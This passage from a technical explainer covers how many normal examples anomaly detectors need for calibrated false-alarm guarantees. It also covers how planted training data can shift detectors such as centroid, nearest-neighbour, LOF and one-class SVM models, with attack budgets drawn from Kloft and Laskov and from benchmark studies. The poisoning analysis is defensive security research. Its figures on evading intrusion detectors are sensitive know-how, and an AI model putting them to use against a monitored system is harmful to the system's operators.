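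The size of this failure is harder to explain. If the images were independent, a true rate of 12.3% or more would occur in only about 1 calibration set in 300. Sampling error in the 786 test images may explain part of the excess, since the true rate could have been as low as 10.2%. The images may also not be independent. Their filenames suggest that they fall into groups, but Deng could not determine whether those groups were separate production batches.

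### An average guarantee and a guarantee with confidence

Conformal methods also set thresholds from held-out scores, but they offer a different guarantee. For a new example, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (m + 1).

If the new example is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. A detector that raises an alarm whenever p ≤ α therefore has a probability of at most α of raising a false alarm on that example. This argument needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence.

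With m calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). For 20 examples, that is 4.8%, so a detector with a 1% target would never raise an alarm. Alarms at a 1% target become possible with 99 examples, about a third of the 299 that the other calculation requires.

The guarantee requires fewer normal examples because it holds on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With m = 99 and a 1% target, the true false-alarm rate averages exactly 1%, but it exceeds 1% for 37% of calibration sets and 2% for about 14%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) distinguishes the mean of the false-alarm rate's Beta distribution, which the conformal guarantee fixes, from the tail, which determines how often an unfavourable calibration set occurs.

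With 59 scores and a 5% target, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the third-highest score. Its false-alarm rate averages 5% across calibration sets but exceeds 5% for 43% of them. The rule with 95% confidence uses the highest of the same 59 scores, and its false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for fewer than 5% of calibration sets.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Wrap*, found the same pattern in an experiment with handwritten digits. They used images of 0, 6 and 9 as normal data and images of 8 as anomalies. They drew 300 calibration sets, each with 865 normal images and 170 anomalies, and used them to set thresholds for a 5% limit on each type of error. On average, a conformal method and PAC-Wrap, which adds a confidence level, both kept error rates roughly within the limit. But the conformal method exceeded the limit for nearly half of the calibration sets, while PAC-Wrap did so for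 fewer than 5%.

A manufacturer that calibrates a thousand pumps separately can expect the high and low false-alarm rates to balance out, so the conformal guarantee, which covers the average rate, describes its total number of false alarms well. The owner of one pump has only one calibration set, and the false-alarm rate it produces may be higher than the average. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) makes a similar objection for medicine, and adds that the average guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, so it can't be used to tell whether a set is too small.

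In the simulations of *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), methods with the stronger guarantee, which holds for the particular calibration set, detected fewer outliers on average than ordinary conformal methods. For a single critical installation, the stronger guarantee is probably worth the missed detections, as long as someone checks how many anomalies the detector still catches.

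Conformal methods need even more calibration examples when anomalies are rare. An operator who wants most alarms to be genuine may use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the p-value cutoff to limit the expected share of alarms that are false. Suppose the limit is 10% and a batch of 10,000 events contains one clear anomaly. For the procedure to flag only that anomaly, its p-value must be at most 0.1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. A conformal p-value can't be that small unless the calibration set has at least 99,999 examples.

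*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes one way around this, which is to fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and read p-values from its tail. These p-values can be arbitrarily small. However, 100 calibration scores are too few to check a threshold that only one in 100,000 normal examples should exceed, so p-values that small depend on the assumed shape of the curve, which is the kind of modelling assumption that the distribution-free threshold avoided.

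### Promising a miss rate as well

If labelled anomalies are available, PAC-Wrap can also limit the miss rate. It uses the normal examples to find the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within their limit, and the anomalies to find the highest threshold that keeps misses within theirs. If the first threshold is no higher than the second, any threshold between them satisfies both limits. The detector can also leave examples unclassified if they score between the two thresholds.

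If the first threshold is higher than the second, normal and anomalous scores overlap too much for a single threshold to meet both limits. Li and colleagues then relax the limits until one can. For a detector that looked for bald people in photographs of celebrities, they had to raise both limits from 5% to 15%. The limits rose to 35% for a dataset of marketing calls and 25% for one of census records. This is useful because the operator learns that no threshold will make the detector meet the original limits.

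By the same calculation as for false alarms, a 5% limit on misses at 95% confidence takes at least 59 anomalies. A pump that breaks down once in ten years would take 590 years to produce that many. For most one-class detectors, the engineer can promise a false-alarm rate but not a miss rate. In some of the team's time-series experiments, only 30 to 40 labelled anomalies were available, so they settled for 10% limits at 90% confidence.

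### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees assume that future normal examples come from the same source as the calibration set. The calculations with a stated confidence level also assume that the calibration examples are independent.

Umsonst and colleagues tested what happens when calibration scores are not independent. They simulated 1,000 thresholds, each meant to keep the false-alarm rate between 4% and 6%, and expected at most 5% of the thresholds to fail. When the scores were independent, 4.2% failed for one score distribution and 2.4% for another. They then used consecutive scores from a detector that accumulates evidence over time, so each score depended on the previous one. With the same number of examples, 34.1% of the thresholds failed.

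Their remedy was to record for longer and pick calibration scores at random from the whole recording, so that few of them were neighbours. On a small laboratory heating system, this brought the failures back below 5% for every target they tried. But the recording lasted less than five hours, and they checked the thresholds on scores from the same recording. Random selection removed the dependence between neighbouring scores but couldn't add conditions missing from the recording. Whether an example counts as independent therefore depends on how the trial collects its data.

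A change in conditions can break a false-alarm guarantee even if every calibration example is independent. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* set thresholds for new products from four or eight clean photographs of each product, then tested those thresholds on altered photographs. With four photographs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, so targets of 1%, 5% and 10% produced no alarms. The table gives the false-alarm rates for the 20% target on MVTec and a second collection, VisA.

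| Change to the test photographs | MVTec, 4 images | MVTec, 8 images | VisA, 4 images | VisA, 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 34.1% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
| JPEG compression | 33.6% | 24.8% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Blur | 21.9% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | 21.4% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 9.8% |

With eight photographs, the p-values come in steps of 1/9, so the highest usable level below 20% is 11.1%. On MVTec, all four false-alarm rates exceeded 11.1%.

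With four images and unaltered MVTec photographs, the false-alarm rate was 21.2%, close to the target, so the noise accounts for nearly all of the excess in the 34.1% rate. Noise and compression raised the anomaly scores of normal MVTec photographs, and false alarms tended to increase most for the products whose scores rose most. On VisA, the typical score barely changed and the false-alarm rates stayed below the target, but the detector caught only about 60% of the anomalies, compared with 88% on MVTec. The same alteration can therefore push false alarms well above the target on one collection of products and have little effect on another, and the calibration images alone couldn't have shown which would happen.

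If the engineer knows how conditions have changed, weighting the calibration examples can help. Suppose 90 of a pump's 100 calibration readings come from cold days and 10 from hot days, and it is now summer. The engineer might give each hot reading a weight of 1 and each cold one 0.05. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) uses the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², to measure the loss from such weighting. Here it is about 21, so the 100 weighted readings are roughly equivalent to 21 unweighted ones.

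### Promises about a product nobody has calibrated

A company that inspects many products may hope to set the threshold for a new product using data from earlier ones. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* examines how much data this would take. Thousands of photographs of screws show how much screws vary, but they cover only one product, so they don't show how much products differ from one another. A distribution-free promise about the false-alarm rate on the next product therefore requires a sample of products.

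Promising a false-alarm rate of 20%, 10% or 5% for a new product category with 95% confidence requires at least 14, 29 or 59 independent categories, respectively. These figures come from the same formula as before, with categories in place of images. They may not be enough, because they assume no false alarms in any of the categories. A standard method based on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for some false alarms, would need at least 60, 240 or 958 categories.

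The collections in the study had 15 categories at most. After reserving some for other steps, the procedure had three or four left to certify a threshold. Even with no false alarms, four categories would support a 20% limit on the false-alarm rate with only 59% confidence. The procedure couldn't certify a threshold in any of the experiment's 960 configurations, so it raised no alarms, as designed.

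Treating each photograph as a separate example gave between 72 and 191 examples, and the procedure found a usable threshold in 37% to 60% of cases. Those thresholds limit false alarms only on the mixture of products already in the collection, not on a new product. A company willing to assume that its products differ only in certain ways could use fewer categories, but the promised false-alarm rate would then depend on that assumption.

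### Dividing a small dataset

Calibration examples have to be separate from the training set, so an engineer with few normal examples must decide how to divide them. With 100 examples, reserving 59 to promise a 5% false-alarm rate leaves 41 for training.

Reserving 59 of 100 examples for calibration leaves 41 for fitting the detector. With ten features and Gaussian data, the Mahalanobis detector fitted to all 100 would need its boundary at a distance of 4.6 to have an average false-alarm rate of 5%. Fitted to 41, it would need a distance of 5.3 for the same rate, and would miss more of the anomalies beyond 4.6. Reserving fewer examples for calibration gives a better detector, but then the engineer can't promise a false-alarm rate of 5%.

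A detector that uses pretrained features has less to learn from the new data, so more of the normal examples can be used for calibration. In the magnetic tile experiment, Deng used only 16 images for fitting and 150 for calibration. The average false-alarm rates were 7.3% and 7.5%, but the detectors caught only about 37% of the defects.

Leave-one-out methods avoid the division by using every example for both training and calibration. They score each of the n examples with a detector fitted to the others, and these n scores form the calibration set. Cross-conformal methods leave out groups of examples instead, so they need fewer fits. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) defines these methods for anomaly detection, along with one that draws repeated random samples. With 100 examples, leave-one-out and cross-conformal methods reduce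 the smallest possible p-value to 1/101, compared with 1/51 for an even division.

For the six pump readings, the held-out scores are 1.70 four times and 2.40 twice. With a threshold of 2.40, the detector accepts the hot day, which scores 2.12, and flags the failing bearing, which scores 2.50. The bearing's p-value is 1/7, or 14%, the lowest possible with six readings. If the six scores had come from a separate calibration set, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate would have been 39%.

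Hennhöfer and Preisach warn that these methods lack the kind of finite-sample proof that exists for a separate calibration set. The n detectors share most of their training data, so their scores depend on one another. The final detector is also trained on one more example than the detectors that produced the calibration scores. The methods work well if removing an example hardly changes the detector, a property called stability.

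One version, which Hennhöfer and Preisach prefer when computing time allows, keeps all n detectors and uses the same detector to score each held-out example and the new example it is compared with. This removes the mismatch in training examples but not the dependence, and it can raise the false-alarm rate. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, matching the detectors increased the rate on unaltered MVTec photographs from 21.2% to 25.7%, against a target of 20%. The simpler version had apparently stayed close to the target partly because detectors fitted to three images gave normal photographs higher scores than a detector fitted to four, which raised the threshold.

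Leave-one-out scores are a sensible way to choose a threshold when the dataset is too small to split, but they don't justify a promise at 95% confidence, because stability is hardest to rely on in small datasets. Removing one of the six pump readings moved the mean by up to 0.4, more than the 0.38 gap between the scores of the hot day and the failing bearing.

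## How far can planted training data move the boundary?

In the pump example, two planted readings were enough to get a failing bearing past the centroid detector, even though the detector learned only from readings it had accepted. The number an attacker needs depends on how the detector updates itself and how much of its data the attacker supplies. Nelson and Joseph worked this out in 2006 for a detector that never discards old data. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces this problem to the design of virus and intrusion detectors. Kloft and Laskov extended the analysis to detectors that forget old data and to attackers who control only part of the new data.

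They preferred mathematics to experiments because a bound on the best possible attack also covers attacks that no one has tried, as long as its assumptions hold.

### What the analysis assumes

The detector starts with n normal examples, all clean, with mean c₀. As in the pump example, its radius r stays fixed and it learns only from examples it accepts. The attacker can only append examples, but knows the method, the training data and the current mean.

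The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular target, such as an exploit (an input that makes a vulnerable program run harmful code). The target lies outside the radius r, at a distance L from c₀. Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement D, the distance the mean has moved towards the target, divided by r.

If the mean moves straight towards the target, the detector accepts the target once D reaches L/r − 1, the target's original distance from the boundary in radii. For the failing bearing, D had to reach 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25.

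### The most damaging point a detector will accept

When a detector with n examples accepts a new example x and keeps all the old ones, its mean c moves by (x − c)/(n + 1). The attacker wants x to be as far from c as possible in the target's direction, but the detector ignores anything more than r from c. The mean therefore moves farthest toward the target when x is on the boundary, on the straight line from c to the target, because a point elsewhere on the boundary would move the mean partly sideways.

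One accepted point can thus move the mean by at most 1/(n + 1) radii. This limit is the same wherever the mean is, so an attacker maximizes the total displacement by taking the largest step every time.

### Detectors that keep all their data

After k planted points, the detector holds n + k examples, so the k-th point moves the mean by 1/(n + k) radii. The total after i planted points is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

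The inequality holds because each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k, and those areas add up to ln(1 + i/n). With six pump readings, two planted readings give 1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 0.268, which is below the bound of ln(1 + 2/6) ≈ 0.288 and just over the 0.25 that the failing bearing required.

Solving for i shows that the attacker must plant i ≥ n(e^D − 1) points. This number grows exponentially with the target's distance from the boundary, because every planted point stays in the average and reduces the effect of later ones. With n = 1,000, moving the mean by one radius takes at least 1,719 planted points, and moving it by five takes more than 147,000.

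The exponential growth gives little protection against targets near the boundary. When n = 1,000, an attacker needs 106 planted points to reach a target 0.1 radii outside the boundary, only slightly more than the 100 needed if every point had the same effect as the first.

### Detectors that keep a fixed number of examples

A detector that keeps every training example also adapts slowly to legitimate changes. After a million requests, each new one has a millionth of the weight in the mean. Kloft and Laskov therefore consider detectors that hold a fixed number of examples, n, and remove one whenever they add another.

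Their simplest rule removes the equivalent of one average example, so the mean moves by (x − c)/n. A planted point on the boundary then always moves it by 1/n radii, and after i planted points

D = i/n.

The total number of examples no longer grows, so planted points do not dilute one another. When n = 1,000, the attacker needs 5,000 points to move the mean by five radii, instead of more than 147,000. Kloft and Laskov conclude that the detector isn't secure against someone who supplies all the new data.

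Other removal rules don't stop planted points from moving the mean. Removing a random example gives the same displacement on average. Removing the oldest example can be worse, because the detector discards its original data first. Until that data runs out, the average displacement after i planted points is (1 + 1/n)^i − 1 radii. With n = 1,000, 1,000 planted points move the mean by an average of 1.72 radii.

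Kloft and Laskov found that displacement still grew in proportion to the number of planted points when the detector removed the stored example nearest to each new one, even though a planted point then replaces something similar. They simulated Gaussian data with n = 100, between 2 and 100 features, and 500 planted points. With few features, displacement was comparable to that of a detector that keeps every example, but with many features, the rule was even less secure than removing an average example.

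They explain this with a rough geometric argument. If n examples share a ball of radius r in d dimensions, each is the nearest example to a region with a radius of about r/n^(1/d). For n = 100, that is 0.1r in two dimensions but 0.95r in a hundred. In high dimensions, a planted point can therefore be almost r away from the "similar" example it replaces.

### Attackers who supply only part of the data

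On a working system, normal data keep arriving and pull the mean back. In Kloft and Laskov's model of this, each new example comes from the attacker with probability β and is otherwise a normal example drawn from a distribution with mean c₀. They use the rule that removes an average example, and assume for now that the detector accepts every normal example, even after the mean has moved.

A planted point increases D by 1/n. A normal example lies, on average, D radii behind the current mean, so it reduces D by D/n. The expected change at each update is therefore

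[β − (1 − β)D]/n.

The attacker's push stays the same as D grows, but the pull of the normal data gets stronger. The two balance when D = β/(1 − β). Starting from zero, the expected displacement after i new examples, including the normal ones, is

E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1 − β)/n)^i] × β/(1 − β).

The factor in square brackets approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the expected displacement stays below β/(1 − β) however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can move the mean by up to 0.11 radii on average, and one who supplies half can move it by up to one radius. A larger n slows the attack without changing this limit.

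Setting the limit equal to the displacement the attacker needs gives the critical fraction, β = D/(1 + D), which equals 1 − r/L. For the failing bearing, it is 1 − 2/2.5, or 20%. Widening the radius to 2.2, which prevented the false alarm on the hot day, lowers the critical fraction to 12%.

The table compares the three results for n = 1,000.

| Target's distance outside the boundary (radii) | Planted points needed, all data kept | Planted points needed, fixed number kept | Critical fraction, fixed number kept |
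|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 60 | 58 | 5.5% |
| 0.179 | 197 | 179 | 15.2% |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 | 66.7% |

To reach the target at 0.179 radii, an attacker who supplies all the new data needs 179 planted points. One who supplies 20% needs about 315, among 1,570 new examples, before the average displacement is large enough. At 16%, the attacker needs about 535 planted points among 3,340 examples. At 15%, the average displacement never reaches the target because its limit is 0.176 radii.

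The displacement in a particular attack can still rise above its average. Kloft and Laskov also bound its variance, and by their formula the long-run standard deviation can be up to 0.027 radii for n = 1,000 and β = 15%. The attacker succeeds if the target falls inside the boundary even once, so a fraction just below the critical one isn't safe with 1,000 examples. With 100,000, the standard deviation is at most 0.003. Kloft and Laskov simulated a detector with 100,000 examples and β = 5%, and the displacement followed the formula closely over 500,000 updates.

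### Attacks on recorded web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to web servers. They recorded 145,069 normal requests at a research institute over ten days and drew a random sample of 2,950. They also generated 69 attacks from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

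Before poisoning, the detector worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.987 over false-alarm rates below 1%, rescaled so that a perfect score is still 1.

In the experiment with full control, the detector held 250 normal requests and removed the nearest example at each update. The attacker needed to replace between 2% and 35% of the training points, or roughly 5 to 88 requests, depending on the exploit. Displacement grew linearly, at about half the rate i/n. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower progress to the approximations needed to turn an ideal point into a real request. These approximations roughly doubled the number of requests the attacker needed but did not prevent the attack.

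They then calculated the critical fraction for each exploit, using 1,000 normal requests and a radius set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The results ranged from 5.5%, for an exploit 0.058 radii outside the boundary, to 15.2%, for one 0.179 radii outside. Five exploits had critical fractions below 10%, and the other 15 had fractions between 13.2% and 15.2%. An attacker who can use any of the 20 would choose the easiest, so the server's security depends on the lowest fraction, 5.5%.

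Kloft and Laskov argue that generating this much traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site. That seems right for a site with millions of visitors, but the server they recorded received only about ten requests a minute. If its detector had trained on every request, an attacker could have supplied 5.5% of the data with about 840 requests a day, or 15.2% with about 2,600. The need to reach a critical fraction is a strong defence only where normal traffic is heavy or something else limits how much one sender can contribute.

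Kloft and Laskov checked the predictions by simulating attacks with the hardest and easiest exploits against a detector that removes an average example. With the hardest exploit, the attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the data and succeeded at 16%; the predicted threshold was 15.2%. With the easiest, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%; the predicted threshold was 5.5%. (The paper's text misprints the lower value as 0.45, but the figure shows 0.045.) The formula was accurate in both cases, but they simulated only two of the 20 exploits.

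### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

The limit of β/(1 − β) holds only if the detector accepts every normal example. In practice, as the mean moves towards the target, some normal examples on the opposite side fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the mean back, and the attack speeds up.

Those rejections are false alarms, which the operator can count. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose a safeguard that stops the detector from learning from new data when the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. In their model, the detector then returns to its original mean. In a 2010 version of the paper, they add that the detector temporarily switches off updates.

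With this safeguard, the expected displacement is at most

[β + α(1 − β)] / [(1 − β)(1 − α)].

Rejecting normal examples helps the attacker in two ways, and the formula has a correction for each. At most a share α of normal examples is rejected and stops pulling the mean back, which gives the factor 1 − α in the denominator. The rejected examples also tend to lie on the side away from the target, so the remaining ones are closer to the target on average, which adds α(1 − β) to the numerator. With α = 0, the formula reduces to β/(1 − β).

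With a 0.5% limit on false alarms, the correction is small. For an attacker who supplies 15% of the data, it raises the upper bound on average displacement from 0.176 to 0.182 radii. The next table shows how large β can be before the bound no longer rules out an attack on average.

| Limit on the false-alarm rate (α) | Largest safe fraction, easiest exploit | Largest safe fraction, hardest exploit |
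|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| 0.5% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 14.3% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 10.7% |

A detector that already raises false alarms on 5% of normal examples would need a limit of at least 5%, at which the bound would offer almost no protection against the easiest exploit. The safeguard works best for detectors with very low false-alarm rates, which are hard to achieve and verify with a small dataset.

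Kloft and Laskov looked for a practical limit on the false-alarm rate by attacking a detector with the hardest exploit and recording the highest rate over 10,000 updates. They repeated this ten times for each fraction of planted data and judged 0.5% a reasonable limit. A lower limit could stop updates almost permanently, while a higher one could let an attack go unnoticed.

They measured the false-alarm rate on 500 normal requests, so a limit of 0.5% allowed two false alarms but not three. For a live system, they suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate reliably. Collecting enough would take longer where data is scarce.

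The safeguard keeps rejected normal data from speeding up the attack, but it doesn't stop an attacker who already supplies enough of the training data. Kloft and Laskov tested their predictions for a 0.5% false-alarm limit in simulated attacks, and the attack with the hardest exploit still succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the training data. The safeguard also lets an attacker who can push the false-alarm rate above the limit stop the detector from adapting, after which ordinary changes in traffic will cause more false alarms.

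### When the bounds apply

The bounds are for an attacker who knows the current mean exactly and can plant any point. A real attacker is likely to be weaker, so the bounds are cautious, as they should be in a security analysis.

The bounds assume a fixed radius and clean starting data, and they could be too optimistic if either assumption fails. If earlier contamination has already moved the mean towards the target, the attacker has less distance left to cover.

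The limit of β/(1 − β) also assumes that the average of the normal data never changes, although a changing average is the main reason to use a detector that forgets. If ordinary traffic drifts by 0.05 radii towards the easiest exploit and the detector follows it, the exploit is left 0.008 radii outside the boundary, and the critical fraction falls from 5.5% to 0.8%.

The bound also requires the attacker's fraction to stay constant. On a server that normally receives ten requests a minute, one planted request a minute makes up 9% of the data. If normal traffic drops to one request a minute overnight, the attacker's fraction rises to 50%. With n = 1,000, eight hours at that level would move the mean by 0.38 radii on average, about twice the displacement needed for the hardest exploit. An operator relying on the bound should estimate β for the quietest period, because a daily average could understate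 the risk.

The bound for the safeguard requires normal data to be symmetric around c₀ along the line to the target. Otherwise, returning the mean to its starting point could favour the attacker. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that some kernels break this symmetry. The close match between prediction and simulation suggests that their web traffic was symmetric enough. However, they used a linear kernel in those experiments, so the results are weaker evidence for detectors with curved boundaries.

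The analysis covers only one type of detector, which *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calls "admittedly quite simple". Later work, including *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, studied more complex models. That paper notes that earlier studies of poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detectors. The centroid bounds hold because each accepted example contributes only a small share of the mean. They therefore don't apply to a nearest-neighbour detector, where a single accepted example can extend the boundary just as far in a training set of a million as in one of ten.

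## Which detectors have been corrupted in experiments, and by how much?

For detectors more complex than the centroid, most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers contaminate the training data, refit the detector and count its errors. In some experiments they add ordinary attack recordings, which could end up in a training set by accident. In others they act as an attacker and select or design the data to mislead the detector. A detector can withstand the first kind of contamination and still fail against the second. Most of the datasets have tens of thousands of normal examples or more, so the results don't transfer directly to a detector trained on sixty.

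### Eleven detectors on water-treatment data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared 11 one-class detectors on recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant used as a security testbed. The recordings contained 395,298 normal readings and 54,621 readings from attacks, each with 44 measurements. Most detectors could train on about 277,000 of the normal readings, but five of them used a random subset of 50,000 to save computing time.

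The team contaminated the training set in three ways. Random injection added randomly chosen attack readings as if they were normal, which could happen if someone mislabelled a recording. Similarity-targeted injection added the attack readings closest to the mean of the normal data. Feature noise slightly altered some normal readings. The team applied each method at four levels, equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set. None of the methods exploits how a particular detector works, so the benchmark is closer to serious accidental contamination than to an expert attack.

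The main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and (1 − miss rate). F1 is high only if the detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. Attacks make up 12% of the data, so a detector that flagged every reading would have an F1 of 0.22.

The last column of the table gives each detector's lowest average F1 across the twelve combinations of method and amount.

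| Detector | Basis of the score | Miss rate, clean | F1, clean | F1, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Rebuilding error over 30 consecutive readings | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LOF | Local density compared with that of 20 neighbours | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| ABOD | Angles to pairs of neighbours | 20% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilding error for one reading | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
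| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a kernel boundary | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Rebuilding error of a linear projection | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| HBOS | Rarity of each measurement in a histogram | 34% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| CBLOF | Distance to clusters, and their size | 39% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Number of splits needed to isolate a reading | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
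| MCD | Mahalanobis distance, fitted without the outermost readings | 32% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The five detectors that did best on clean data also lost the most performance. Even at the lowest level, 1%, random injection reduced LOF's F1 to 0.40, the nearest-neighbour detector's to 0.34 and ABOD's to 0.31. In their worst conditions, these three did no better than a detector that flagged everything. Each missed more than about 70% of attacks in at least one condition, compared with 14% to 23% on clean data.

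The ordinary autoencoder declined more gradually and reached its lowest F1 with 10% random injection. Its miss rate stayed among the lower ones, which suggests that much of the decline came from false alarms. The LSTM autoencoder, which uses a network designed for sequences, fell to an F1 of 0.44 with 1% random injection, and larger amounts did almost no further damage. Its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others, because it evaluates 30 readings at a time and was tested on separate data.

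### Why the best detectors on clean data lost the most

As in the pump example, readings planted close to an attack can make a nearest-neighbour detector accept it, and here five are enough. LOF has a similar weakness, because an attack reading surrounded by planted ones has about the same local density as its neighbours.

ABOD (angle-based outlier detection) measures how much the angles formed at a reading by pairs of its neighbours vary. The angles vary little for an isolated reading because its neighbours all lie in roughly the same direction. Planting readings on its other sides makes it look as if it were in the middle of the normal data.

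The more stable detectors summarise the training set as a whole. HBOS (histogram-based outlier score) divides each measurement into ten ranges and counts the readings in each. Adding 1% more readings can't change any range's share by more than about one percentage point, so readings in a previously empty range still look rare. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most, and these depend on all the readings. Each tree in the isolation forest uses 256 readings, and at the 1% level two or three of them would be planted. A few splits still separate readings that are very unlike the rest.

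Summarising also explains why these detectors did worse on clean data. The isolation forest missed 42% of attacks even when its training set was uncontaminated. The attacks it caught were probably so far from normal that the planted readings made little difference. Catching subtler attacks requires a boundary that follows the data closely, and a few training examples can shift such a boundary.

This explanation is plausible, but 11 detectors on one dataset can't establish a rule. MCD (minimum covariance determinant) had the lowest clean F1 and still lost 0.13. The researchers also tuned some detectors much more than others, trying 426 configurations for the autoencoder while leaving most older methods close to their default settings.

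### How the benchmark's design affects the results

SWaT has one reading per second, and for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, the team split the readings at random into training and test sets. Readings taken seconds apart during the same attack could therefore appear in both sets. At the 1% level, the team added about 2,800 attack readings to the training set, or one in every 20 attack readings in the whole dataset, so many test readings would have had a near-copy in the training set. Even a random subset of 50,000 training readings would include about 500 of the added readings, if the team drew it after contamination.

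The benchmark is therefore a fair test of what happens when the same attack appears in training and later in use. An attacker would want this overlap, and it can also happen by accident if an intruder is already active while the owner records the baseline. The results probably overstate how much the planted readings would help a different attack go undetected.

After each contamination, Ozbek and colleagues chose a new threshold to maximise F1 on clean validation data that included labelled attacks. This favours the detectors, and the researchers acknowledge that clean validation data may make their results optimistic. An owner with no recorded attacks can't choose a threshold this way, and if attack readings have slipped into the training set, they may well be in the calibration set too. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration readings come from an attack and score higher than all the normal ones.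 An engineer who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would set the threshold near the fifth-highest score, and about half of such attacks would then go undetected.

Feature noise hardly affected any detector, but the noise was small. Its standard deviation was 15% of each measurement's, so altering 10% of the readings would increase a measurement's variance by only about 0.2%. The result is weak evidence that detectors would tolerate a sensor that drifts steadily in one direction.

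### Accidental contamination in network traffic

Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) found the same variation among neural networks in an earlier experiment, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*. They added randomly chosen attack records to the training data of six deep detectors, at contamination levels of 5%, 8% and 12%. They used three datasets of simulated network traffic, each with between 148,517 and 16.2 million records, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table gives F1 without contamination and with 12%.

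| Detector | Approach | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUAD | Autoencoder that repeatedly reselects its training data | 0.97 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.68 → 0.44 |
| DSEBM | Learned "energy", low for normal data | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.79 | 0.33 → 0.32 |
| ALAD | Rebuilding error of competing networks | 0.95 → 0.83 | 0.89 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.35 |
| DAE | Rebuilding error of an autoencoder | 0.94 → 0.70 | 0.94 → 0.81 | 0.63 → 0.42 |
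| NeuTraLAD | Comparison of learned transformations | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.62 → 0.25 |
| DAGMM | Density of the compressed data | 0.94 → 0.41 | 0.86 → 0.78 | 0.42 → 0.16 |

All six scored similarly on clean KDDCUP data, but their losses ranged from 0.04 to 0.53. Losses also depended on the dataset. DUAD lost almost nothing on NSL-KDD but more than a third of its F1 on the newest collection, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where some attacks look much like normal traffic. DSEBM was the most stable on that collection, but its F1 was only 0.33 to begin with.

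Nkashama and colleagues warn that results on the two older collections may be misleading because the attacks in them are out of date. Attacks also outnumber normal records in KDDCUP, so the team swapped the labels, treating attacks as normal data. The results from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 therefore deserve the most weight.

Contamination sometimes increased false alarms instead of misses. With 12% contamination on KDDCUP, DSEBM still caught 99% of anomalies, but the share of its alarms that were genuine fell from 94% to 87%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 5% mixed contamination made the autoencoder flag more normal traffic but detect some types of attack better. As in the SWaT benchmark, the researchers used labelled attacks to help choose thresholds, which affects how the damage divides between false alarms and misses.

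Contamination with a single type of attack was more dangerous. When 1% of the autoencoder's training data consisted of traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, overall F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.53, and the detector missed every botnet attack in the test. A detector can therefore keep most of its overall F1 while failing completely on the one attack that matters. In a dataset of this size, 1% could be about 67,000 records. An attacker could not easily insert that many unnoticed, but a botnet already active during recording could plausibly generate them.

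### A one-class SVM that fell to chance

Attackers can choose their data deliberately rather than at random. Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, tested a one-class SVM that monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. The attacker knew the model and could add attack traces equal to 5% to 20% of the normal training traces. The researchers compared three ways of choosing them: those nearest to the detector's boundary, those furthest from it, and a combination chosen by an optimisation algorithm.

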